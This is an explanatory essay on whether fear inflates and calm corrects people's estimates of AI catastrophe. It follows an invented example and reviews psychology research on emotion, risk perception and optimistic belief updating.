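# Anxiety and estimates of AI catastrophe: whether fear inflates them and calm corrects them

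## What it means for a frightened estimate to be biased

People who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) often estimate the chance that it will lead to catastrophe. They call this number p(doom), short for "probability of doom", a term that has recently spread from AI researchers to newspapers. Some people first choose their number while badly frightened and lower it when they feel better. Either fear distorted the earlier number, or calm distorted the later one, or neither feeling had much effect on either number.

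Suppose that Ruth, who has never thought much about AI, spends a week reading about how it might kill everyone, and sleeps badly. At the end of the week, she puts the chance that AI causes human extinction, or something comparable, by 2050 at 80%. A month later, when she is sleeping well again, she puts it at 20%. Which estimate should she believe?

Ruth's bad week is invented but realistic. Coleman (2026), in *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*, reports that therapists are seeing more people with fears about AI. The subject has become a regular part of one Silicon Valley therapist's workday, including with clients who don't work in tech.

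### What a doom estimate is

Ruth's two figures are doom estimates. A doom estimate is a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe within a stated period. It must specify both the outcome and the period, but people often leave one out in public discussion. Some speakers mean literal extinction by "doom", as Scribner (2026) notes in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. These outcomes have different probabilities. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats existential catastrophe as a family of endpoints (extinction, irreversible collapse, permanent disempowerment) and warns against directly combining estimates that use different endpoints or time horizons.

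The deadline matters as much. A commenter under Isaac's *Stop talking about p(doom)* describes people who expect today's language models to stall short of human-level AI, but who also expect human-level AI to be hard to control when it does come. They can consistently give a low probability of catastrophe by 2030 and a high one by 2100. Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) quotes an estimate that specifies both the outcome and the deadline. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, puts the probability that AI kills all humans above 10% "within the next decade".

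An estimate can change greatly with the question. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of AI experts and others from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The survey also asked about an AI catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years. The median expert put the chance of that at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and at 1% and 10% if it is rapid. These answers range from 0.08% to 62%, and no change in fear is needed to explain the range. If Ruth had been thinking of one of these questions in her bad week and another a month later, her number could have fallen without her changing her mind about anything. The case has her name the same outcome and the same year both times to rule this out.

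With the question fixed, her odds (the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not) have fallen sixteenfold, from 4 to 0.25. Neither figure is based on a record of past cases. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, has put his own number at 10–20%, but Scribner reports that he says of people who produce such numbers, "They're just giving you their gut feeling." If he is right, it would not be surprising if fear affected their estimates.

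### Whose fear, and fear of what

Psychologists distinguish state anxiety, which is how anxious someone feels now, from trait anxiety, which is how anxious that person tends to be. An easy-going traveller may feel state anxiety when the plane drops and forget about it soon after landing. Someone who worries before every flight, exam and phone call from the doctor has high trait anxiety. The State–Trait Anxiety Inventory, a questionnaire by Charles Spielberger and colleagues, measures the two separately. *Are You Happy?*, a study validating a measure of happiness, describes the inventory as having twenty items about how the respondent feels at that moment and another twenty about how the respondent usually feels. The items are statements such as "I feel calm", and each set yields a score between 20 and 80.

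Ruth's bad week is one of acute distress, a form of state anxiety in which strong fear or anxiety lasts from minutes to weeks. She wants to know what happened within one person, so a finding that habitually anxious people give higher doom estimates than calm ones would not settle her case, because it compares different people. *Does Personality Influence the Quality of Life of Patients with Brain Tumors* gives Spielberger's definition of trait anxiety, which includes a readiness to see situations as threatening even when they are objectively harmless. That definition works well enough for fears of lifts and spiders, but nobody has shown AI to be either harmless or dangerous, so a high score on a trait anxiety questionnaire cannot by itself show that someone's doom estimate is too high.

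The other distinction is between incidental and integral emotions. An incidental emotion has a cause unrelated to the thing being judged. *The role of emotions in cancer patients' decision-making* gives the example of a patient who must choose a treatment while still angry about an argument with a spouse. An integral emotion is caused by the thing being judged, like the fear a person feels when a bear suddenly appears. The two often occur together. In *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2016) imagine someone eating ice cream in a sunny park when a charity worker approaches with a photograph of a starving child. The pity is integral to the decision whether to give, and the good mood from the sunshine is incidental to it. Both may affect the donation, because people can mistake an unrelated mood for a reaction to what is in front of them.

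Most of Ruth's fear is integral, because it is about AI, the thing she is judging. If she also quarrelled with her sister that week, the lingering upset is incidental, and none of her 80% should come from it. Her fear of AI is harder to dismiss. It came from arguments she read, and if those were good arguments, the fear at least reflects a real reason for concern. But she counts the same evidence twice if she raises her estimate because the arguments seem strong and then raises it again because they terrified her.

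Fear of a subject does not always raise a person's estimate, and may keep it low by discouraging them from thinking about the subject. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) admits that he actively resisted thinking hard about the question because he worried about the moral responsibilities that might follow. He wondered whether, if he came to believe in a 30% chance of everyone dying within five years, he could look his small grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce it.

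### Three claims that come apart

A friend tells Ruth that her 80% was "only anxiety" and that she can trust the 20%. The friend is making three claims:

- Fear raised the number above what Ruth would have written without it.
- The raised number was less accurate than the one she would have written without fear.
- The later, lower number is more accurate than the frightened one.

Accuracy here means how close stated probabilities are to how often such events occur. The claims are easier to tell apart in an example where, unlike with AI catastrophe, we can count the events. Suppose that on a flood plain of similar houses, 30 in every 100 flood within ten years.

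A homeowner in an ordinary mood gives his house a 5% chance of flooding. He then watches a disaster film that contains no information about his river, and in his fright he raises his estimate to 35%. This is inflation, a rise in judged probability that comes from emotion and not from evidence. The true frequency is 30%, so fear moved his estimate from 25 points too low to 5 points too high, which made it more accurate.

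His neighbour would have said 25% in an ordinary mood, which is 5 points out. The same film frightens her into saying 50%, which is 20 points out. A month later, tired of thinking about the river, she says 5%, which is 25 points out. Fear made her estimate less accurate, and her calm estimate is worse still. This can happen because the number a person gives after calming down need not be the number she would have given had she never been afraid. During that month she may have talked to friends, read other things, or wanted very much to be done with the subject.

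The gap between the owner's fright and his error is an example of the distinction the philosopher Thomas Kelly draws in his book *Bias* between a biased process and a biased result. Kelly defines bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. A review in Public Discourse (2023) illustrates the distinction with a pollster who uses a bad method, interviewing only people from one small Californian city, but gets the right answer because the city happens to be a perfect sample of the United States. Volz and Hertwig (2016) similarly write that emotions are not rational or irrational in themselves, and that how reasonable their influence is depends on how well they fit the environment.

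An estimate can also be wrong without fear being the cause. A critic of Kelly's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that people long ago concluded from the evidence they had that the sun goes round the earth. On the critic's view they were mistaken but not biased, because a belief should fit the evidence and theirs did. Kelly would also count a systematic departure from the truth as bias. Ruth's 80% could be unbiased by the critic's standard and biased by Kelly's if everything she read that week came from one side and she weighed it fairly. If she then spent the following month reading the replies and came down to 20%, her second number may well be better, though her nerves had nothing to do with the change.

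"Biased" is an imprecise word for Ruth's purposes, and in ordinary speech it is also a criticism. Berker's *Comments on Kelly* (2025) argues against positing a separate, non-critical sense of the word. "Inflation" is more useful because it leaves open whether the inflated number was a mistake.

### Why waiting until 2050 will not help

The flood plain has many houses to check estimates against, but the catastrophe Ruth is thinking of either happens by 2050 or doesn't, and both of her estimates allow for either outcome. If it happens, her 80% estimate will have given that outcome four times the probability that her 20% estimate did, and if it doesn't, the 20% estimate will be favoured by the same factor. That is very little evidence. Two heads in a row favour a two-headed coin over a fair one by just as much, and few people would accuse anyone of cheating on that basis.

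Forecasts of extinction are even harder to check. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist known for scoring experts' predictions, requires a forecast to have an objective measure and a deadline. Harford observes that setting a deadline and waiting is "not wholly satisfactory as a tactic" when the forecast is the death of all humans. Anyone alive to check in 2051 will also find that extinction did not happen, so the lower estimate will score better however great the danger really was.

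Another difficulty, which Lohn (2026) raises in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, is that a single percentage hides how much of the uncertainty about AI catastrophe is ignorance. Most of it is, because AI catastrophe has no history of repeated events. Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Going by those sides, the probability of a star is one in three. Your confidence that a star will come up can be only one in six, because you know of just one star. If the question is whether a star could come up, four in six is a fair answer, since all three hidden sides might have stars.

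The last two answers are about 67% and 17%, not so far from Ruth's pair. On the bad night she may have been asking herself whether AI could kill everyone, and a month later whether she was sure it would. If so, neither number need be wrong, but she mistakenly recorded them as answers to the same question. Lohn also shows that a stated 25% may come from someone with substantial evidence on both sides or from someone with almost none on either, so we can't tell from Ruth's percentages how much evidence she had.

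The evidence about fear must therefore come from judgments that researchers can score, and each of the friend's claims needs a different comparison. To test whether fear raises estimates, researchers can frighten some people, chosen at random, and compare their estimates with those of the rest. The random choice makes it unlikely that the groups differ only because the frightened people had read different things. To test whether the raised estimates are less accurate, researchers need the outcomes of many events. If frightened people give a hundred separate events an 80% chance each and calm people give the same events 20%, the calm people are more accurate as long as fewer than fifty of the events occur. To test the claim about calming down, researchers need the same people to answer before and after they calm down, and outcomes to check both answers against.

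A 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk gathered predictions from 169 domain experts and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by then. Across four outcomes on AI progress, the superforecasters had given what happened an average probability of 9.7%, and the domain experts 24.6%. But accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with participants' beliefs about existential risk, so short-run accuracy did not show whose long-run estimates to trust. Applying research on fear to AI forecasts calls for even more caution, because most of it concerns risks unrelated to AI.

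### Three views of the fall from 80% to 20%

One view is that fear inflates estimates and calm corrects them. Frightened people show attentional bias, meaning that they notice threatening material sooner than neutral material or stay with it longer. They also treat mood as information, reading their current feeling as evidence about the thing they are judging. On this view, Ruth corrected an error when her dread lifted and she moved to 20%.

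Others hold that fear improves judgment. People in an ordinary mood, they argue, have an optimism bias, a tendency to judge bad outcomes less likely for themselves than the evidence warrants, and fear makes them face what they would rather avoid. On this view, Ruth judged the risk more accurately in the bad week, and her revision to 20% is motivated reassurance, meaning she lowered her estimate because the lower number feels better, regardless of the evidence.

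Or mood may hardly matter, and doom estimates may depend far more on what people have read, whom they trust and how they understand the question. If so, Ruth would learn almost nothing about either number from knowing how she felt when she wrote it, and would have to look at her reasons.

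## The case that fear inflates estimates and calm corrects them

The friend who put Ruth's 80% down to anxiety could cite some well-known experiments. In the early 1980s Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky, psychologists at Stanford, found that people who had just read a short, sad newspaper story gave higher estimates for deaths of all kinds than people who hadn't, even though the story contained no information about how common those deaths were.

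### What a sad story does

Johnson and Tversky describe four experiments in *Affect, Generalization, and the Perception of Risk* (1983). They told participants that the study was about newspaper reporting and had them read an account of one person's death. Participants then estimated how many people die each year from various causes, in a questionnaire that appeared to belong to a different study. The stories were graphic but contained almost no information about frequency, so reading that one man had died of leukaemia was no reason to raise an estimate of how many people it kills.

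In *Affect and the Perception of Risk*, Tversky and Johnson (1981) list four ways a story about one cause of death might affect readers' estimates of risk. Readers might leave their estimates unchanged, which would be the justified response. They might raise their estimates only for the cause of death in the story. They might also raise them for similar causes, so that readers of a leukaemia story would give higher figures for lung cancer but not for plane crashes. Or they might raise their estimates for all causes of death.

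In the first two experiments, people who had read about a death gave estimates about 40% higher than people who hadn't. Estimates for the cause in the story rose no more than estimates for unrelated causes, although the experiments were designed to detect such a difference. The direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size, because one person may guess 500 deaths where another guesses 50,000, and a few very large answers can raise the mean.

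Experiment 3 makes it less likely that the stories about deaths raised estimates simply by bringing other deaths to mind, with emotion playing little part. Johnson and Tversky added a story in which a series of bad things happens to the main character but nobody dies and nothing is dangerous. It raised estimates by almost the same amount as the stories about deaths did. Estimates also rose for nonfatal misfortunes newly added to the questionnaire, such as divorce and bankruptcy. In Experiment 4, a happy story lowered estimates.

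However, the sad stories made people generally miserable. Their readers said they felt more depressed, and Johnson and Tversky did not specifically set out to frighten them. The happy story is also a problem for the friend's argument, because its readers' estimates moved even though they had no better evidence than anyone else. If Ruth wrote down her 20% on the last day of a holiday, her good mood may have pushed that number down just as her bad week pushed the other one up.

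The effect is also too small to account for Ruth's two numbers by itself. Suppose she would have said 20% if she had never been frightened. Raising that by 40% gives only 28%. Her odds would go from 0.25 to about 0.39, but they would have to reach 4 for her to say 80%. A week of terror may raise estimates far more than a few paragraphs of sad news, but if it doesn't, most of the difference between her numbers came from something else.

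### Frightening news after September 11

To learn what fear does, researchers have to compare it with other unpleasant feelings, such as sadness and anger. Jennifer Lerner, a psychologist then at Carnegie Mellon University, and three colleagues did this with a national sample of 973 Americans, aged 13 to 88, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They published the results in *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (2003). *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (2003), by Fischhoff, Gonzalez and others on the same team, describes the survey procedure more fully.

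Respondents took the survey at home in November 2001, and the researchers randomly assigned each one to a fear, anger or sadness group. People in the fear group wrote about what made them most afraid in the September 11 attacks, in enough detail that a reader might become afraid too. They then saw a picture and heard an audio clip warning of anthrax and bioterrorism. The anger group wrote about what made them angry, and their clip was about people in an Arab country celebrating the attacks. The sadness group's clip was about a pregnant woman whose husband had died in the World Trade Center.

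Everyone then estimated, first for themselves and then for the average American, the probability from 0% to 100% that each of eight events would happen within twelve months. Five of the events involved terrorism, such as being hurt in an attack. The other three were catching the flu, being the victim of a violent crime other than terrorism, and dying from any cause.

Frightened people gave higher probabilities than angry people. The same was true when the researchers looked at the fear and anger that people already felt, regardless of the clips. Men gave lower estimates than women, and differences in emotion accounted for 60 to 80% of that gap. The Washington Post (2003) reported that respondents on average put their own chance of being hurt in a terrorist attack in the coming year at 20% and the average American's at 48%. Both figures were far too high, and angry and frightened respondents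 alike overestimated the danger.

This is better evidence for Ruth's friend than the sad stories, because the researchers set out to cause fear and chose at random who would feel it. But it doesn't show that fear raised anyone's estimates, because the survey had no group in an ordinary mood. The frightened people may have given higher estimates than the angry ones only because anger lowers estimates. A year later, the team surveyed the same people again and included a neutral group. According to Lerner and Tiedens (2006), in *Portrait of The Angry Decision Maker*, the angry people were more optimistic than both the frightened people and the neutral ones. That result doesn't show whether the frightened people gave higher estimates than the neutral people, which is what the friend needs to know.

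The fear clip also carried a warning. Someone who hears about anthrax on the news may reasonably conclude that an attack is more likely, which would be a response to evidence, perhaps poor evidence, rather than to a feeling. The estimates of routine risks help separate the two, because nothing in the clips was about influenza. Lerner and Tiedens report that people's emotions about September 11 affected their estimates of catching the flu, though their example is anger rather than fear.

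Another difficulty is that some of the terrorism questions were about things that fear itself can cause, such as having trouble sleeping because of the situation or traveling less than usual. A frightened person who expects to sleep badly is probably right. But worrying about being hurt in an attack doesn't make it happen, and Lerner says in Carnegie Mellon News' *Study Reveals Impact of Fear, Anger on American Perceptions of Terrorism* that the frightening stories raised estimates of that risk too, while the angering ones lowered them.

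### How a feeling could become a number

Psychologists have two main explanations for this. One is mood as information, which Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore proposed in 1983. When a question is too complicated to work through, people consult their feelings instead. *Beyond valence* (Lerner and Keltner, 2000) gives the example of rating your satisfaction with your life as a whole. Most people report how they feel at the moment rather than weighing up their marriage, job and health.

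Schwarz and Clore telephoned people on sunny and rainy days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. People reported less satisfaction on rainy days, unless the interviewer had first asked about the weather. That question led them to attribute their mood to the rain, so they stopped treating the mood as evidence about their lives. The effect depends on people mistaking the source of a feeling, and it shrinks when someone points out the mistake.

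On this account, Ruth asks herself how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. She can't calculate the answer, so she consults her feelings and notices that her heart is racing and she feels sick. She assumes that anything that makes her feel this bad must be very likely, and writes down 80%. A month later she asks the same question, notices no such feelings, and writes down 20%, though her reasons haven't changed. If this is what happened, part of her 80% came from how she felt, and she was right to remove that part.

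But Ruth got her 20% in the same way. Feeling calm is no more a fact about AI than feeling sick is, and someone who infers danger from a racing heart can just as easily infer safety from a slow one. Mood as information therefore gives her a reason to distrust her first estimate but little reason to trust her second. To trust the second, she would need to have reached it by some other method once fear no longer interfered.

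Anxious people seem to find it especially hard to stop judging risk by their feelings. Gasper and Clore (1998), in *The Persistent Use of Negative Affect by Anxious Individuals to Estimate Risk*, reminded people that their bad feelings might have a cause unrelated to the risks they were judging. People low in trait anxiety then relied on those feelings less, but people high in trait anxiety kept using them.

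Arntz, Rauner and van den Hout tested a more extreme form of the habit in *If I Feel Anxious, There Must Be Danger* (1995). Participants imagined situations and rated how dangerous they were. The researchers varied whether the situation was dangerous and, separately, whether the person in it felt anxious. Participants without an anxiety disorder based their ratings on the facts of the situation. Those with an anxiety disorder also took the anxiety as a sign of danger, even when the description made clear that the situation was safe. Whether this pattern applies to Ruth depends partly on how anxious she is when she isn't having a bad week.

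Anger is a problem for the simple form of mood as information. Anger feels bad, so angry people ought to think the world is dangerous, yet in Lerner's survey they saw less danger than frightened people did. Lerner and Dacher Keltner had already proposed a second account, the appraisal-tendency framework, which predicts this difference. An appraisal is a person's judgment of a situation, often made without noticing. The framework uses six dimensions of appraisal that earlier researchers had identified: how certain the situation seems, how pleasant it is, how much attention it attracts, how much effort it will take, who is responsible, and whether people or circumstances control what happens.

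Fear and anger differ most on certainty and control. An angry person knows what happened and who is to blame, and thinks something can be done about it, while a frightened person doesn't know what will happen and feels powerless to affect it. Lerner and Keltner argue that each emotion prepares people to deal with its cause, and that its appraisals persist and influence whatever they judge next. A frightened person therefore tends to see new situations as uncertain and out of control. People generally rate hazards as riskier when they seem poorly understood or impossible to control, so fear raises estimates of risk and anger lowers them.

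Lerner and Keltner first tested the idea in a small study of 97 students at the University of California, who filled in questionnaires on how prone they were to fear and to anger. The students then estimated the yearly number of deaths in the United States from twelve causes, such as strokes, floods and brain cancer, knowing that 50,000 people a year died in car accidents. Fearful students gave higher estimates and angry students lower ones. The effect of fear was modest. The statistics they report imply a correlation of about 0.24 between fearfulness and the estimates once anger is held constant, so fearfulness accounts for roughly 6% of the remaining differences between students.

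This study compared different people, so it doesn't show what a bad week did to Ruth. Lerner and Keltner acknowledge that fearful people might have faced more danger in their lives, although they cite evidence that angry people lead riskier lives. Their next paper, *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001), is more useful to her because they also induced the emotions. People they made afraid were more pessimistic about events such as having a heart attack at 50 or developing gum problems than people they made angry. Angry people's estimates were closer to those of happy people than to those of frightened people. A sense of control explained part of the difference, as the framework predicts.

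It's unclear how this applies to AI. Ruth has little control over what AI companies do, and nobody is certain where the technology is going, so she could make both appraisals even when calm. Fear may therefore change her view of AI less than her view of her gums. But it could still make her overlook the control that others have, such as the engineers who test the systems and the governments that might regulate them.

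Lerner and Keltner also suggest that an emotion stops affecting people's judgments once the problem that caused it has been solved, even if they still feel the emotion. They cite an experiment in which people learned of a crime and then decided how harshly to treat defendants in unrelated cases. Anger made them harsher only if the criminal had escaped punishment. The problem Ruth feared, AI, was still unsolved a month after her bad week. If her fear faded because she got tired of it or busy at work, the framework doesn't clearly predict that she will now judge the risk accurately.

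They also found evidence for a second remedy, paying attention to how one is judging. When people expect to justify their decisions to someone else, incidental anger affects them less. Ruth could have tried this during the bad week itself by writing down her reasons for 80% as if a sceptical colleague would read them.

If Ruth had spent the following month furious with the people who run AI companies and then lowered her estimate to 20%, her friend would have been pleased to see the fear gone. But anger brings a sense of certainty and control, and on Lerner and Keltner's account it could have lowered her estimate with no more justification than fear had for raising it.

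### Fear of AI as an addiction

Some people have made this case directly about AI. Valentine, a writer who co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, spent about a decade trying to save the world. He says he realised in 2020 that he had been using fear of the world's end "like an addictive drug". He has since tried to offer a way out of that fear to people who are as frightened of AI as he was.

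Valentine argues that the body's fear response doesn't suit the danger of AI catastrophe. A pounding heart and quick breathing prepare a person to fight or run away, which is useful if survival depends on what that person does in the next few minutes. Someone who sits at a desk reading about AI catastrophe in that state is, in Valentine's word, hallucinating, since there is nothing in the room to fight or run from.

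He thinks the alarm is really driven by an older pain that the person finds unbearable. Thinking hard about AI covers up the pain, much as drinking does for an alcoholic, without treating the cause. When the thinking stops, the pain returns, so the person goes back to thinking about AI. He points out that when a shooting is in the news, some people are sad and others are overwhelmed. They have all heard about the same event, so he looks for the explanation in the people and in what the news stirs up in them.

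As a remedy, he advises frightened people to pause when thoughts of AI come up, notice the fear as a sensation in the body for a few seconds without adding a story to it, and then carry on with the day. The process is slow, and he warns against forcing it. He compares the eventual result to sobering up and finding that the great ideas of the night before were not so great.

Valentine's conclusion is narrower than the one Ruth's friend wants. He claims that frightened people can't see the danger from AI clearly or know what to do about it. He says repeatedly that he is not denying the risk, allows that the usual arguments for it may be perfectly correct, and doesn't predict that sober people will give lower estimates. If he is right, Ruth should set aside her estimate of 80% and think again when she is sober, though she might reach the same number.

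The step from bodily alarm to hallucination is the weakest part of the argument. Suppose a woman is locked in a room without water, and the door has a five-digit combination lock. At one attempt a second, she would need nearly 28 hours to try every combination. Nothing she does in the next few minutes will decide whether she lives, but she is in real danger and her fear is not a mistake about it. A defender of Valentine can correctly reply that panic won't help her with the lock, but that doesn't make her panic a misperception.

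He also protects his view from criticism, which should make readers wary. When he imagines someone asking about the real problem of AI, he answers that the need to ask comes from the addiction. A frightened person who accepts this can't object without seeming to display a symptom. His evidence is his own recovery and what he has seen in the people around him. Some readers recognise themselves in his description and say it helped them. Others have never been frightened in this way and still expect AI to wipe out humanity, and his account can't explain their belief.

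*Varieties of doom* treats doom as a set of overlapping outcomes to which people often bring their full fear of death. It observes that when someone is talked out of one outcome, their anxiety moves to another. This could happen because the person was anxious first and then looked for reasons, or because they reasonably had several separate worries and had heard a good answer to only one. To tell which, one would have to know whether the person already took the second outcome seriously before giving up the first.

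### When the fear is about AI itself

An obvious objection to applying these experiments to Ruth is that her fear is mostly integral, meaning that it comes from the risk she is estimating. The sadness of Johnson and Tversky's readers was incidental, because it came from a newspaper story about a stranger that had no bearing on how many people die in floods. If good arguments caused Ruth's fear, it would be strange to dismiss it for the same reason.

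The usual reply is that distress about AI is rarely just about AI. Ruth, for example, was sleeping badly, and NPR (2015) reported Lerner's view that sleep deprivation seems to worsen the biases that come with fear and anger. Ruth learned nothing about AI by losing sleep, so any amount her tiredness added to her 80% estimate was not based on evidence, even though AI was what kept her awake.

Distress from other sources can also get mixed in with fear of AI. Suppose that Ruth had recently moved to a new city and had nobody to talk to in the evenings. She would have felt low that week whatever she was reading, but after an evening alone with articles about extinction, she might have attributed the feeling to AI. Another person may have dreaded death since childhood, worried about nuclear war at fifteen and about the climate at thirty, and now worry about AI. If they treat that dread as a reaction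 to AI, they make the same mistake as people did on Schwarz and Clore's rainy days, but with no interviewer to draw their attention to the source of the feeling.

So some of Ruth's distress was probably incidental, and the experiments give her a reason to discount that part's effect on her estimate, though they don't measure how large the effect was. Someone whose life was otherwise going well, and who lost sleep only on the night after reading a persuasive argument, would have much less to discount.

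A survey of Americans about terrorism by Lerner and her colleagues also offers some evidence on integral emotion itself, since most of the fear was fear of terrorism. In an interview that Schneier (2008) reproduces in *Security Perception*, Lerner points out that, unlike in the laboratory studies, the national sample had strong feelings about the attacks and knew a lot about them. The team did not know beforehand whether fear and anger would still have opposite effects on people with such feelings and knowledge, but they did.

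People tend to think that a technology with large benefits has small risks, and vice versa, although a technology can easily have both large benefits and large risks. In *The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits*, Finucane and colleagues (2000) think that people derive both judgments from a general feeling about the technology. The inverse link between the two judgments grew stronger when participants had to answer quickly. When the researchers gave people information meant to make nuclear power seem better or worse overall, judgments of both its risks and its benefits shifted. In the same way, somebody who has grown fond of a chatbot might underrate the dangers of AI.

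Strong integral fear doesn't always change the estimate, though. Loewenstein, Hsee and colleagues (2001) argue in *Risk as Feelings* that people's emotional reactions to a risk often differ from what they believe about it, and that when the two differ, the emotion often determines what they do. A man who is terrified of flying may know that the plane is very unlikely to crash, say so if asked, and still take the train. If Ruth is like him, her terror could have kept her up all night without changing her estimate, and her 80% would have come from what she had read.

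Integral fear is also much harder to study in an experiment. A researcher can make people sad with a story that contains no facts about floods, so any change in their estimates of floods must come from the sadness. But it is difficult to make people afraid of AI without telling them something about AI. That information may give them a reason to change their estimates, and the fear might change them too, so the researcher can't tell how much of the change came from fear.

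## The case that fear sharpens judgment and calm dulls it

Some psychologists doubt Ruth's friend's assumption that calm people judge risks fairly. They have found that people in an ordinary mood readily lower their estimates when they learn that a misfortune is less likely than they thought, but raise them less when they learn that it is more likely. If fear removes that habit, Ruth may have weighed the evidence better in her bad week than in the month after it.

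### Learning from good news and bad news

Much of the evidence comes from the belief updating task. A researcher names a misfortune, such as burglary, and you estimate the chance that it will happen to you. The researcher then tells you how often it happens to people like you. If the figure is 30%, that is bad news if you guessed 20% and good news if you guessed 40%. After about forty misfortunes, you estimate your chances again, and the researcher measures how far each estimate has moved towards the figure you saw.

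People typically revise their estimates more after good news than after bad, and even a small difference adds up. Suppose that during her calmer month Ruth alternates between thirty reassuring articles about AI and thirty equally strong alarming ones. Each reassuring article lowers her estimate by 5 percentage points, and each alarming one raises it by only 3. Her estimate falls from 80% to 20%, even though the evidence was evenly balanced.

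Garrett, González-Garzón and colleagues (2018), in *Updating Beliefs under Perceived Threat*, tested whether this habit survives fear. They analysed the answers of 35 people in London. The researchers had told 19 of them, chosen at random, that they would finish by giving a speech on a surprise topic in front of a camera and a panel of judges. They also showed them the room where the panel would sit and gave them six hard maths problems to try in thirty seconds. The other 16 expected to write a short essay that nobody would judge, and got easy problems. The people expecting a speech became more anxious and sweated more. Nobody had to give the speech in the end.

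The people who expected to write an essay learned more from good news than from bad, while those who expected to give a speech learned about equally from both because they gave bad news more weight. Both groups responded to good news about the same, and the speech group remembered the figures no better.

The speech had nothing to do with burglary or card fraud, so this fear was incidental. It didn't raise the estimates people gave before they saw any figures, which averaged about 30% among the threatened people and 31% among the others. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a rise of two or three points. It is unlikely to have missed a rise of about twelve points, which would match the 40% relative increase Johnson and Tversky found after sad stories.

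This is a problem for the simple view that fear inflates estimates. It suggests that a frightened person who learns nothing new will keep roughly the same estimate, while one who gets bad news will raise it more than a calm person would. Ruth spent her bad week reading arguments that AI might kill everyone, and fear may have led her to take seriously what she would otherwise have dismissed.

It's less clear that the threatened people's beliefs became more accurate. Across both groups, the first estimates were on average close to the true figures, so there was no general optimism for fear to correct. People can also learn equally from good and bad news but still learn the wrong amount. For example, someone who lives in a guarded block of flats has good reason to keep her estimate of her burglary risk below the average.

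Garrett and colleagues also gave the task to 28 firefighters in Colorado, at their stations between calls. The more anxious a firefighter felt, the less they favoured good news. But the researchers hadn't caused this anxiety, so something else about the anxious firefighters may explain the result. The more anxious firefighters also seemed to learn less from good news, which doesn't improve judgment.

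The researchers warn that this response to threat could do harm if it goes on too long or no longer reflects reality. A person who keeps absorbing bad news may grow more pessimistic, feel more threatened as a result, and absorb still more. Ruth was frightened for a week, much longer than the hour or so that the Londoners were under threat.

### Learning less from good news

The COVID-19 pandemic was a much longer threat. Khalid, Morlaas and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating*, gave a version of the task to 123 people in France. They tested 58 either in October 2019, before the outbreak, or in June 2022, after the state of emergency had ended, and the other 65 during the first lockdown or in May 2021. People gave more weight to good news than to bad before the pandemic, stopped doing so during it, and did so again afterwards.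 Twenty-eight people from the 2019 group repeated the task in the first lockdown, and they also stopped favouring good news.

This looks like the London result, but the Londoners stopped favouring good news by learning more from bad news, while the French participants did so mainly by learning less from good news. Both changes narrow the gap between learning from good news and learning from bad, but only the first improves accuracy. Suppose burglars will break into 30% of the similar houses in a town. One resident puts his own risk at 10%. After hearing the true figure, he moves to 15% if he is calm and 20% if he is frightened, so fear helps him. Another resident puts her risk at 50%. She moves to 40% if she is calm but only to 45% if she is frightened, so fear keeps her further from the truth.

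If Ruth was like the French participants, her bad week made her slower to take in the replies to the case that AI is dangerous, and no better at taking in the case itself. She may have stayed at 80% too long as a result.

Khalid and colleagues also report that people's revisions became more Bayesian during the pandemic, which seems to support the case for fear. Bayes' rule is a theorem about how far new evidence should move a belief. Suppose you think the average person has a 40% chance of being robbed, but that yours is only 10% because you live somewhere quiet. You then learn that the average is really 30%. Your original odds were one sixth of the average person's (0.11 against 0.67). The researchers' version of the rule keeps that ratio and applies it to the new average odds of 0.43. This gives you odds of about 0.07, so your estimate should fall from 10% to about 7%.

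Following this rule makes your estimates consistent but not necessarily accurate, because it starts from your belief that your risk is far below average. If your neighbourhood is no quieter than anyone else's, a perfectly Bayesian revision lowers your estimate from 10% to 7% when the right answer is 30%. Khalid and colleagues didn't check how many of the misfortunes happened to their participants, so their study can't show whose final estimates were more accurate.

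The Bayesian result is also weaker than it sounds. The researchers compared twelve mathematical models of how people revise their beliefs, and estimated that the leading Bayesian model during the pandemic best described only 43% of participants. When they fitted a Bayesian model to the whole sample, they found that people revised their beliefs on average about 42% as far as Bayes' rule requires. They caution that a good fit doesn't show that people reason this way.

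The researchers also did not measure anxiety. They asked some participants to rate their risk of dying from COVID-19, but only afterwards. Those who felt at greater risk favoured good news less. Participants tested outside the pandemic came to a laboratory, while those tested during it took part online. Lockdown also changed much in people's lives besides how frightened they were.

### Whether calm people are really too optimistic

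The argument so far depends on calm people really favouring good news. In 2016, Punit Shah, Adam Harris and three other psychologists argued that the task may only make it look as if they do.

The robbery example illustrates one of Shah and colleagues' objections. You estimated your risk at 10% and then saw that the average was 30%, so the researcher counts this as bad news and expects your estimate to rise. But you had thought the average was 40%, so the news was good and you were right to lower your estimate. The researcher will wrongly record you as ignoring bad news. Shah and colleagues also simulated perfectly rational people, who appeared to favour good news too. When they asked real people about pleasant events instead of misfortunes, people changed their estimates more after bad news, which is hard to explain if they were trying to stay cheerful.

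Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, replied that the mislabelled answers are too few to matter. In two earlier studies, researchers had also asked people to estimate the average person's risk and used that estimate to sort the news into good and bad. People still revised their estimates of their own risk more after good news. Garrett and Sharot also objected that nearly all the simulated people rated themselves safer than average, a pattern they didn't find in real participants' answers.

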